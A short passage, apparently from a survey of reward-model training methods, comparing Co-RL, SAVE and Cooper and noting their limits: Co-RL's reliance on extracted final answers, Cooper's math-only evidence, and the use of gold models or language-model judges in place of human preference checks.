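| Co-RL | Other model's majority vote | Yes |
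| SAVE | Reward model's own scores | No |

Co-RL needs no answer key, but it counts votes by extracting a short final answer from each response. This makes it hard to apply to essays, since two good ones rarely match word for word. The evidence for Cooper comes only from mathematics problems with known answers. Its developers expect it to extend to any field where tools can partly check answers, but they list the dependence on such tools as a limitation. For open-ended writing, the experiments with retraining in rounds relied on a gold model, and the SAVE experiments relied on a language-model judge, so neither shows that people would prefer the resulting answers.
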